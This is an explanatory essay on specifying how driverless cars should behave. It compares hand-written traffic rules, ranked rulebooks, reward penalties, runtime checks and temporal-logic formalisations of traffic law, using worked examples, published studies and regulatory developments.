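# Hand-written rules and learned behaviour in the safety specification of autonomous vehicles

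## What it means to specify how a driverless car should behave

A driverless car is one whose hardware and software do all the driving, under stated conditions, without human supervision. Engineers call that hardware and software an automated driving system (ADS). In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, a robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, reports driving more than 200 million miles this way.

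A behaviour specification states what a driverless car should do, separately from the software that makes the car do it. People need such a statement of good driving before they can judge the car. Parts of the specification are hand-written rules, which people state explicitly in code, logic, numbers or law. Much of the driving itself now comes from learned policies, which are software that learns its behaviour from recorded driving or from practice in simulation. The open questions are which behaviours people write down, who writes them, and with what results on the road.

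### One scene, from sensors to steering

Suppose a driverless car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane on a two-way street. The centre line is solid, which generally means drivers must not cross it. Another car is approaching in the opposite lane.

Traditional driving software divides the work into a chain of modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives the usual order as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van, a solid line, and an oncoming car 145 metres away moving at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). This already requires some judgement, because a van that is unloading and a van that is waiting for a queue to move look much the same for the first few seconds, and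 only the unloading one is worth driving round.

Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next several seconds. The oncoming driver will probably hold speed but might slow down to make room, and the van might pull away. The planner then chooses the driverless car's path. If passing the van takes five seconds and 25 metres of road, and the oncoming car covers 70 metres in that time, the two cars will still be 50 metres apart when the driverless car is back in its lane. That leaves enough room to pass, but measurements can't determine whether the car should cross the solid line to do so. Control turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

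Many developers now train much of this chain as a whole. An end-to-end system goes from sensor input to a planned path, or straight to steering and acceleration, with few or no hand-written steps between. Developers do this mostly because separately built modules can work poorly together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. The same survey notes that end-to-end systems still have internal structure, but their parts are trained together to improve the final driving behaviour.

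A rule about solid lines needs something to refer to, so it matters how much of the system's internal structure people can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise in which the learned components pass dense numerical codes to one another but also output recognisable objects and road features that other software can check. If a network turned pixels directly into steering angles, it would output no labelled line, and the checking software would have to detect the line itself.

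### The specification and the software

How the car should deal with the van depends on the country, which is one good reason to keep the specification separate from the software. According to *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021), the UK Highway Code generally forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer one is solid, but explicitly allows them to cross, if it is safe, to pass a stationary vehicle. French law had no such exception, according to Morignot and Nashashibi's *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012). Their opening example is nearly the same, with a truck unloading furniture beside a continuous line. A car that strictly obeyed the law would have to wait until the truck moved, and behind a broken-down car it could wait for hours.

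A car that waits all afternoon behind a van rather than cross a solid line meets the strict specification, but the specification is faulty because it makes the car useless to passengers. If a car in Britain crosses a solid line with no van in the way because its cameras mistook the line for a broken one, the specification is sound and the software has failed to meet it. These faults need different repairs, but they are easy to confuse after an incident, when people can see only that the car did the wrong thing.

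The law doesn't always settle what people expect, either. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) used a close variant in which a slow cyclist is ahead, the road has solid double yellow lines, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger must reach a meeting on time. The researchers asked experts what everyone in the scene would do next, and why.

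### Four places where a written rule can act

A rule can be part of the planner, as code that chooses the path. Morignot and Nashashibi wrote such a rule for the stopped truck. If the car has stopped behind another stopped vehicle, the opposite lane is clear and the waiting time has run out, the car crosses the line next, even though the program lists that crossing as illegal. A variable for the "driver's emotion" represents the waiting time. "Relaxed" keeps the car where it is, and "Nervous" lets it cross. Morignot and Nashashibi left the number of seconds between the two to cognitive psychology. Their rule language also could not express "there is no vehicle in that lane", so another mechanism had to supply a list of clear lanes.

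*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) instead ranks the rules, so that the planner breaks a lower-ranked one when it cannot satisfy them all (rulebooks develop this idea). Staying off a solid lane line ranks above staying off a dashed one, and both rank above the speed rules. In one test scene, the planner breaks a speed rule by stopping the car rather than changing lanes. In another, it passes a double-parked vehicle because there is room inside the lane. A planner that treated the solid centre line in the same way would wait behind the van unless it had room to pass within the lane.

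The rule can instead act as a runtime check, software that tests each proposed path against explicit limits during the drive and rejects or changes any path that breaks them. The check works however the path was produced, so it can also be used with a learned planner. The best-known set of formulas for such a check is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) presents as a layer separate from the AI that makes the driving decisions. Waymo's cars have a validation layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer "AI-based", so people may have written the limits while part of the software that applies them is learned.

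Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", while competitors were increasingly relying on single end-to-end systems. The engineering argument is reasonable, but it also favours Waymo, the firm with the longest head start. In the van scene, a check of this sort would block a path that met the oncoming car. It would also block a safe crossing of the line unless somebody had written in that exception.

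In training, a rule becomes a reward or a penalty. Waymo trains its driving software in simulation this way, and Nebot and Berrio Perez list collision avoidance, correct yielding and legality among the outcomes that developers can reward. The rule is then no longer absolute, because other penalties can outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Suppose the designers set a penalty of 10 points for crossing a solid line and a tenth of a point for each second of delay. Other things being equal, the best policy crosses the line whenever the expected wait exceeds 100 seconds. That threshold follows from the ratio between the two penalties rather than from a written rule, and a trained policy will only approximate it.

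People can also apply a rule from outside the software, as a test or a legal duty. The British government's draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which it put out for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026), begin with compliance with traffic law and the Highway Code. An assessor can hold any car to that standard, however its software works. Under another of the principles, comparisons with human drivers should use drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so that a common bad habit does not become the benchmark. A car that learned all of its driving is therefore still subject to written rules, some of them before it leaves the simulator.

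### Stop at red, and drive with due care

Traffic law contains both explicit rules and open-ended duties. An explicit rule specifies what to do under a given condition, such as stopping at a red light. An open-ended duty sets a standard, such as driving with due care, and the driver must work out what it requires in the circumstances. In 2019 Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to carmakers, made a similar distinction between explicit and implicit rules. It judged the explicit ones easy for an autonomous vehicle, which would always stop at a stop sign.

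The hard parts of an explicit driving rule are the facts it depends on, its exceptions, and the other authorities that can override it. "Stop at red" takes one line of code once the software has established that the light is red, that the light governs this lane, and that no police officer is waving traffic through. If an officer is waving traffic through, the car should go. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether Waymo's cars still failed to stop for school buses after a software recall meant to fix the problem, according to Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo issued another recall that month over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions, which Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, connects with a wider difficulty in following human instructions.

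An open-ended duty raises an earlier problem, because it contains no test to program. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft United Nations rules for automated driving, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and notes that the text sets no quantitative performance requirements. UN News (2026) reported in June that the regulation requires driving at least as good as a competent human driver's, but competent driving is hard to define. When the British government asked what "careful and competent" driving is, respondents gave no clear definition and mostly listed behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. Some suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The draft *Automated vehicles* principles contain no such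 target, partly because small early fleets would not yield enough data to show whether a company had met it.

The guidance on these rules also needs clarifying. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a British proposal that changed the wording of the guidance on the UN duty to avoid unreasonable disruption of traffic. The new wording makes clear that a car may join from a slip road or wait at an unprotected turn, even though other drivers then have to adjust their speed. A car that waits behind the van for ten minutes while a queue builds up might be disrupting traffic unreasonably, but so might one that pulls out and makes an oncoming driver brake. Engineers have to settle such cases by choosing their own numbers or giving a network examples to learn from.

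### Who is driving, and where

The tests in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* included a BMW whose lane-change assistance took no account of the type of line. On a four-lane country road, it would have changed lanes across a double solid centre line. This would be a serious defect in a driverless car, but the BMW had a human driver, whom the law expected to know what the line meant.

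Driver assistance can steer and brake, but unlike with an automated driving system (ADS), a human must supervise it and remains responsible. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard whose terms most laws and companies use, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's account of the latest revision describes Levels 1 and 2 as driver support and Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready, but the system works only within set limits. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than vehicles, since a driver can switch a feature off or take the car where the feature does not work.

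A system's level of automation depends on whether the driver must watch the road and answer for the result, not on how much of the driving the system can do. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle the steering, lane choice and junctions all the way to a destination, but it is still driver assistance because the driver keeps both duties throughout. The wording in SAE's chart, which Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) reproduced, is "You are driving", even with feet off the pedals. The international motoring federation FIA warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention as a result.

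The distinction between supervised and driverless systems also affects how to interpret incident data. A crash record for a supervised system measures the software and its supervisor together. If the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the software's error may leave no public trace. A driverless car has no driver to intervene. Waymo similarly says that human supervisors may unconsciously smooth over situations that only appear once the car drives alone. Comparing the two kinds of record directly would therefore make the supervised system's software look safer than it is.

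Every ADS short of Level 5 has an operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather, lighting and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. The draft UN text requires manufacturers to describe all of these conditions, and the British draft makes staying within them a separate safety principle. The domain is itself a blunt, hand-written rule. If it excludes snow, the car should not be on a street where snow hides the centre line, even if it could have coped well. A company can also narrow the domain quickly, without retraining the system. Hogan reports that in November 2026, after California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, the company suspended freeway driving across the country.

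A car may still meet a situation inside its domain that its software cannot resolve, and a person elsewhere can then help. In remote assistance, that person advises the car while it keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving the person operates the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They answer questions from the car's software, which can reject their answers. Tesla told a US Senate inquiry that its operators can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that none of the seven companies in that inquiry would disclose how often its staff intervene.

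For the blocked lane, an assistant might confirm that the van is unloading, and the car's own rules or training would then determine what it does. A wrong answer can lead the car to act wrongly. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant replied "No", although the bus's stop arms were out, and the car drove past them, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

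## Rulebooks: measuring violations and ranking rules

A car stuck behind a delivery van may have no way forward that satisfies every rule. It can cross the solid line, pass too close to the van, or keep its passengers waiting. A rulebook specifies which of these is least bad. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, and a priority order determines which rule to violate when the car can't satisfy them all. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company owned by the parts maker Aptiv, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). The company used rulebooks in its own cars.

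### Outcomes, rules and priorities

A rulebook ranks outcomes called realizations. A realization is everything that happens in a scene, including the movements of all the other road users. It doesn't include the car's software, so engineers can apply the same rulebook to a hand-written planner and a learned one. The formalism has no notion of an unacceptable outcome, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car still has to choose the least terrible one.

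A rule is a function that gives each realization a number, with zero for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. A speed rule that gives 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise scores 46 km/h in a 45 km/h zone the same as 90 km/h. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can no longer avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

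The priority order is a mathematical pre-order, so one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or they can have no ranking relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable surface ranks equally with respecting the lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals have no ranking relative to each other.

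The order of the rules determines how outcomes compare. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x does worse, x does better on some higher-priority rule. It is strictly better if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. Censi and colleagues prove that this ordering can't produce cycles, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

### The blocked lane, worked through

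Suppose the opposite lane is clear and the car has three options behind the van. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Shortfall in clearance to the van | Distance over the solid line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 30 s |
| Cross the line | 0 | 2 m | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 0.4 m | 0 | 0 |

If clearance ranks above the other two rules, squeezing past is worse than either waiting or crossing the line. Waiting does worse than squeezing past on delay, and crossing does worse on the line rule, but both do better on clearance, which takes priority.

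Waiting and crossing tie on clearance, so the choice between them depends on the other two rules. If the line rule outranks the delay rule, waiting is better. If the delay rule ranks higher, crossing is better, even if the delay would be only three seconds. If the rulebook doesn't rank these two rules against each other, neither option is better, because each does worse on one rule without doing better on a higher-ranked one. A planner could then choose either and comply with the rulebook.

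Giving the line and delay equal rank also leaves the two options incomparable at first, but engineers may then merge the two rules into a single score, such as a weighted sum. If one metre over the line counts as much as w seconds of delay, crossing by 2 metres scores 2w and waiting 30 seconds scores 30, so crossing is preferred whenever w is below 15. Penalties in training involve the same kind of trade-off, but here it applies only between rules that somebody has declared equally important.

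Censi and colleagues ran a similar scene on the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe. They gave top rank to a rule against staying blocked, which ruled out waiting. When they ranked clearance next, above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to give the stationary vehicle room. When they swapped those two rules, the path stayed inside the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

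### Adding local rules without undoing the rest

A rulebook's writers can deliberately leave two rules unranked. Censi and colleagues imagine an international rulebook that each country completes for itself. They allow three operations: ranking two previously unranked rules, merging equally ranked rules into one score, and adding a new rule below all the existing ones. They prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook.

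Suppose the international version puts the clearance rule first and leaves the line and delay rules unranked relative to each other. Britain could then rank delay above the line for stationary vehicles and France could do the opposite, but in both countries squeezing past would still rank below the alternatives. This works only if new rules go at the bottom. If a city added a rule against obstructing traffic and placed it above clearance, squeezing past would rank above waiting, and the city would have overturned the international rule even though nobody had edited it.

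### Finding the best path

Because a planner has to pick one path, developers first complete the order so that every rule has a place in it. The planner then compares paths lexicographically, the way words are alphabetized. It keeps the paths that violate the top rule least, then keeps those among them that violate the second rule least, and so on.

This approach, which engineers call minimum-violation planning, is older than rulebooks. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes a planner that builds a network of possible motions by random sampling. The planner looks for the least unsafe trajectory that reaches the goal, and uses a measure such as travel time only to choose between equally safe ones.

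This is difficult to do while the car is moving. The program in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again, working upwards through the combinations until it finds a path. Three groups of rules give at most eight combinations. Censi and colleagues expected to need about 200 rules in a dozen groups to fully cover the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, which would give up to 4,096 combinations. The search usually tries fewer, since it stops at the first combination that works. Each optimization took less than a hundredth of a second, but every combination requires a series of them along the path.

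*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* avoids the search by converting the ranking into points. With three rules, satisfying the first earns about 8.1 points, the second 4.0 and the third 2.0, so the first outweighs the other two together. The planner solves two optimization problems regardless of the number of rules, and it could replan 7 to 10 times a second on a powerful desktop computer. The drawback is that the points depend almost entirely on whether the car satisfies a rule. The severity of a violation mainly breaks ties, so crossing the line by half a metre loses nearly as many points as crossing it by two metres.

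A team led by Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company owned by Daimler Truck, gave up strict priority. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort their rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and give each tier a far heavier penalty than the one below. A single optimization then handles all the tiers, but a big enough gain in comfort can in principle outweigh a small violation of a safety rule. Planning time still varied widely, from a median of 28 milliseconds to a maximum of 5.74 seconds, in which a car at 10 metres per second travels 57 metres. With a time limit, the slowest plan took 104 milliseconds, but on 11.9% of occasions the planner ran out of time and used the best plan it had so far. The slow cases were concentrated in the hardest scenes, where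 the priorities presumably matter most.

### Do people agree with the ranking?

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against human judgement in *The Reasonable Crowd*. Most of them worked at Motional, a driverless-car company. They built 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them, most of which broke several rules. They then showed 65 annotators pairs of videos of the same scene and asked which driving was more reasonable. The annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

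Experts wrote the 14-rule rulebook without seeing the crowd's answers. For each pair of drives, Helou and colleagues compared the most important rule that each drive broke and, if it was the same rule, how badly each drive broke it. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because it did not rank clearance on the left against clearance on the right. It agreed with the crowd on 78.9% of the rest. A random forest, a learned model that is hard to interpret, reached 82.3% using the same rule scores. The median annotator agreed with the crowd 84.1% of the time.

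These averages include many pairs on which annotators were split. On the most evenly split pairs, the rulebook (with a small learned model filling its gaps) scored 57.4%, not much better than chance, but those pairs hardly had a right answer. On the pairs where annotators were nearly unanimous, it scored 86.8% and the random forest scored 93.3%. I think most readers would find the result on the near-unanimous pairs more worrying, because the rulebook went against a clear human judgement about one time in eight.

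The learned models made a worse mistake, however, on a pair in which the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. The rulebook ranked hitting the pedestrian as worse, as did 29 of 34 annotators, but the random forest and a simpler learned model both ranked it as better. About 14% of the pairs involved collisions, which was not enough for the models to learn a ranking that takes one line to write in the rulebook. The test was also fairly easy for both the rulebook and the learned models, with sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

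### Small violations of important rules

In another pair, one drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the close pass as the better drive because it treated being on the wrong side of the road as the more serious violation, but all 14 annotators chose the drive that strayed.

This is the main objection to strict priority. Suppose squeezing past the van would leave the car one centimetre short of the required clearance. If the clearance rule ranks first, the car would have to wait instead, whether for 30 seconds or an hour.

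Helou and colleagues suggested ignoring violations below a threshold, and Wongpiromsarn builds this into the definition of a rule. Each rule has a tolerance, and only the excess above it counts. With a tolerance of five centimetres, the one-centimetre shortfall no longer counts, so the car squeezes past instead of waiting. It would still wait an hour to avoid a six-centimetre shortfall. The threshold usefully moves the abrupt change in behaviour to a point where people are less likely to mind it, but doesn't remove it.

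Thresholds matter more when the planner has to account for uncertainty. The original rulebooks judge outcomes after the fact, whereas a planner has to choose before it knows what the oncoming driver will do. Wongpiromsarn therefore scores each path by its risk over the possible reactions of other road users. This risk can be measured as the average violation, the worst case, or the average of the worst few per cent of cases. Under strict priority without a threshold, the car would wait for ever if crossing the line carried even a one-in-a-billion greater chance of a collision than waiting. So somebody has to specify an acceptable risk of collision, which is uncomfortable to publish even though every car on the road already carries some such risk.

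The calculation also becomes harder. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, acknowledges that a planner with limited computing time generally can't find the exact set of best policies. The method instead returns a policy with a proven bound on how far it falls short at each priority level. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast risk can change as the policy changes, and that limit may be hard to establish on a real street.

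### Learning the order from data

If people disagree with a rulebook, developers can try to learn a better one from their judgements. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 rules, sorted them into groups and tested the ranking of the groups on the *Reasonable Crowd* data. Their fixed order agreed with the crowd 80.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 85.97% when they let a program swap groups separately for each scene, keeping safety at the top. An exhaustive search of the possible orders did no better, so reordering those groups could not match about 14% of the crowd's judgements.

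One scene suggests why. Several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the default order favoured swerving away to restore the clearance. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The program could match their preference by ranking predictability above clearance in that scene, but the clearance rule did not consider who had caused the violation.

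The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

Other researchers use machine learning to produce the rules themselves. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) describes a system that learns both the logic of its rules and the numbers in them from examples of good driving. Good examples alone can teach it very little, because they also fit a rule that accepts any car that is either in its lane or at a safe distance, or even a rule that is always true. The system therefore tightens its rules step by step during training to eliminate such uninformative ones.

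A model can also decide which rules apply. *DriveCritic* (2025) collects cases in which a standard score differs from human preference, including human drivers who got zero for lane keeping because they had moved out slightly to pass a stopped vehicle. In *DriveJudge* (2026), a model that handles both images and text interprets the scene and selects which hand-written checks to run. This deals with exceptions that nobody listed in advance, but it gives up some of the rulebook's main advantage, because an engineer who wants to know why a check didn't run has to work out why a neural network left it out.

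### Scoring planners against a rulebook

A rulebook can also be used to test driving programs. Chang and colleagues searched simulated scenes for failures by two programs, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They weighted each broken rule by its priority and scaled the total from 0 to 1. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based program did marginally better, at 0.127 against 0.134. In near-accidents it did much worse, at 0.470 against 0.252. Two research programs are weak evidence for any general claim about rules and learning, but the reversal shows how much a program's score depends on the choice of scenes.

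A planner's score also depends on which rules are counted. Hajieghrary and colleagues scored their planner on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo and compared it with a replay of the human driver's actions. Over 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner matched the human on average, although it did two to three percentage points worse on keeping to the drivable surface and the speed limit. It was about 10 points behind on two further rules, which measured how closely the car followed the human's recorded path. A planner that chose a different but equally good path would score lower on those two rules.

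### Who chooses the order

Someone has to decide how to rank the rules, and some of the choices are grave. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues tested their planner on a collision it could not avoid. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the best path swerved into the opposite lane, because that gave the car more distance to slow down before it hit something. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked above the rest, the best path kept the car in its lane, where it hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. This second ranking protects the company from blame, but the car hits the other vehicle at a higher speed.

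Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices. They want national or global regulations, set after public debate, to fix the priorities that concern safety and liability and leave the rest to manufacturers. They put human safety at the top and regard every other ranking between groups of rules as open to discussion. This division of labour is sensible, and the refinement operations suit it well. The need to choose also exists without a rulebook, because a weighted sum or a trained network trades clearance against delay too, though less visibly.

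Crowd data is a weaker source of authority for ranking rules. Annotators recruited online can show that a clearance threshold is too strict, as Helou and colleagues found for pedestrians on the pavement. But five of the 34 annotators preferred the drive in which the car hit the pedestrian, and few people would want to settle that ranking by vote. A single ranking of the rules may also not be enough. Chang and colleagues give the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress might outrank keeping to the correct side of the road. Someone would then have to write a rule for switching between rankings.

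### When the car misjudges the scene

Every violation score depends on measurements. The car needs the van's position to calculate that it is 0.4 metres short of clearance, and it must detect that a line is solid to score its distance over it. Most of the evidence so far avoids this problem. Hajieghrary and colleagues used a simulator that gave their planner the exact position of everything, and Helou and colleagues calculated their scores from simulated scenes.

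Risk measures offer a partial answer, because the range of possible outcomes can include perception errors as well as the behaviour of other drivers. If the car assigns a 20% probability to the line being solid, the planner can take into account the risk that crossing it is a violation. This works only if the car's probability estimates are realistic. If its perception system mistakes a solid line for a broken one and assigns zero probability to its being solid, crossing scores zero and the rule's rank makes no difference. An investigator with a map and the same rulebook would score the same drive at two metres over the line.

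## Translating traffic law into formal logic

A rulebook must assign a number to every violation, but legislators wrote traffic law for people to read. Engineers have to turn each sentence of the law into a formula before software can check whether a car obeyed it. Many use temporal logic, a family of formal languages for stating what must be true and when.

### Stop, give way, go

The rule at a stop sign is to stop at the line, give way, and then go. Linear temporal logic, the simplest of the temporal logics, takes statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is stopped", and combines them using "and", "or", "not" and time operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The first part of the rule becomes ¬cross U stopped, meaning the car does not cross the line until it has stopped. A stop of a tenth of a second satisfies this formula, and linear temporal logic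 has no direct way to set a minimum duration.

Metric temporal logic adds time limits. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it to write the German stop-sign rule. With shortened names, their formula is:

G( (passing line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light) → O( G[0, 3 s]( line ahead ∧ standing still ) ) )

G means "always", O means "at some earlier time", and the arrow means "if, then". In plain English, whenever the car passes the line at a stop sign where no traffic light is working, it must already have stood still in front of the line for three seconds.

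A separate formula for giving way requires that, when another vehicle has priority, the car either stay out of the junction or avoid endangering that vehicle. The Munich researchers defined "endangering" in terms of the area where the two paths cross. While the car is in that area, it must not make the other vehicle brake, and the other vehicle must not arrive there within the next second. If the other vehicle goes first, the car must wait half a second before following it into the area.

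Neither formula makes the car go. A car that sits at the line all day satisfies both, so engineers would have to add something like this, with an invented limit of five seconds:

G( (stopped ∧ way clear) → F[0, 5 s]( crossing ∨ ¬way clear ) )

F means "at some later time". Once the car has stopped and the way is clear, it must cross within five seconds unless the way stops being clear.

### Measuring how badly a car broke the rule

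These formulas are either true or false, so they can't measure how bad a violation is, as a rulebook requires. Signal temporal logic builds its formulas from inequalities, such as "speed is at most 0.1 metres per second". Each inequality has a margin, and the margins combine into a robustness value for the whole formula. This value is positive if the path satisfies the rule and negative if the path violates it. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, since a single failure makes them false, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

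For the stop, the calculation finds the lowest margin in each three-second stretch before the line and takes the highest of these as the score. A car that stands still for the full three seconds scores 0.1. One that rolls through at a steady 1.5 metres per second scores 0.1 − 1.5, or −1.4. A car that halts for 2.8 seconds, braking and pulling away at 2 metres per second squared, scores about −0.1 because it is barely moving at either end of its best stretch.

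*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) uses robustness to turn legal rules into scores for motion planning, and a rulebook can do the same. However, the full stop rule also requires the car to be within a metre of the line, so taking the smallest margin means comparing metres with metres per second. Engineers have to decide how large an error in distance is as bad as a given error in speed.

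### German rules and German drivers

The Munich group began with motorways. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues gathered rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first restated each rule precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check its meaning, then defined the terms and wrote the formulas.

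Researchers formalised nine traffic rules, including those on safe distance, overtaking on the right and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles. They had to choose many of the numerical values in the rules, and then tested eight of the rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways.

| Rule | Some of the choices behind the formula | Vehicles that complied |
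|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.3 s reaction time; 3 s to restore the gap after another car cuts in | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limit | Speed must also allow a stop within the field of view, set at 200 m | 77.92% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | "Abruptly" means harder than 2 m/s², or that much harder than the vehicle ahead | 94.93% |
| Don't overtake on the right | In a queue, passing "slightly" faster means by less than 20 km/h | 99.17% |
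| Don't impede traffic | Impeding means driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted or suggested speed | 99.79% |
| All eight rules together | | 36.56% |

Nearly two-thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule within a few seconds. No vehicle broke the other three rules, on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but the situations those rules cover never arose.

The safe-distance figure depends heavily on the chosen numbers. The required gap is the distance the following car covers while reacting and braking, minus the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. When both travel at 130 km/h, the formula requires about 14 metres. If the vehicle ahead is a lorry travelling at 80 km/h, the required gap is about 52 metres. The formula assumes a short reaction time, which suits a computer better than a person. With a reaction time of one second, the gap at 130 km/h would grow from 14 metres to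 39, and even more drivers would presumably fail.

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised five rules for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. The law tells drivers to stop at yellow if they can, which they interpreted as being able to stop without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and police hand signals, and assume a clear view of the junction.

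In recordings from two real junctions, about 90% of vehicles complied with the stop-sign rule, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so complied automatically. The compliance rate among those that did pass one was therefore lower. Most of the offenders rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it. A police officer might well ignore either, but both violate the formula.

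### Two teams, the same two rules

If the numbers and definitions are partly a matter of choice, different engineers may produce different versions of the same law. To test this, Motional, which uses rulebooks, and Kontrol, which makes software that checks whether vehicles obey traffic law, each had a team independently translate the same two Nevada rules. One rule, on yielding, relies on judgement, while the other, on turn signals, contains explicit distances. The teams agreed beforehand only on a template, which covered each rule's purpose and legal source, the conditions under which it applies, and a logical statement of what counts as a violation.

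Motional's and Kontrol's teams used much the same mathematics for space and time but read the law differently. Motional's team looked for the purpose of each rule, and its versions were broader and stricter than the text. Kontrol's team followed the wording closely and assumed that other sections of the law covered whatever was missing. It also wanted to check rules during the drive, so it chose its mathematics partly because the checks could run quickly and use the information a moving car would have.

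The yielding rule doesn't define yielding or make clear who must give way when two cars approach together or at very different speeds. Engineers also have to decide whether the car must stay out of the whole junction or only the part where the two paths overlap. If they choose the overlap, checking compliance may require predicting where the other car will go, and companies do this in different ways. So the same drive could be legal under one company's formula but not another's.

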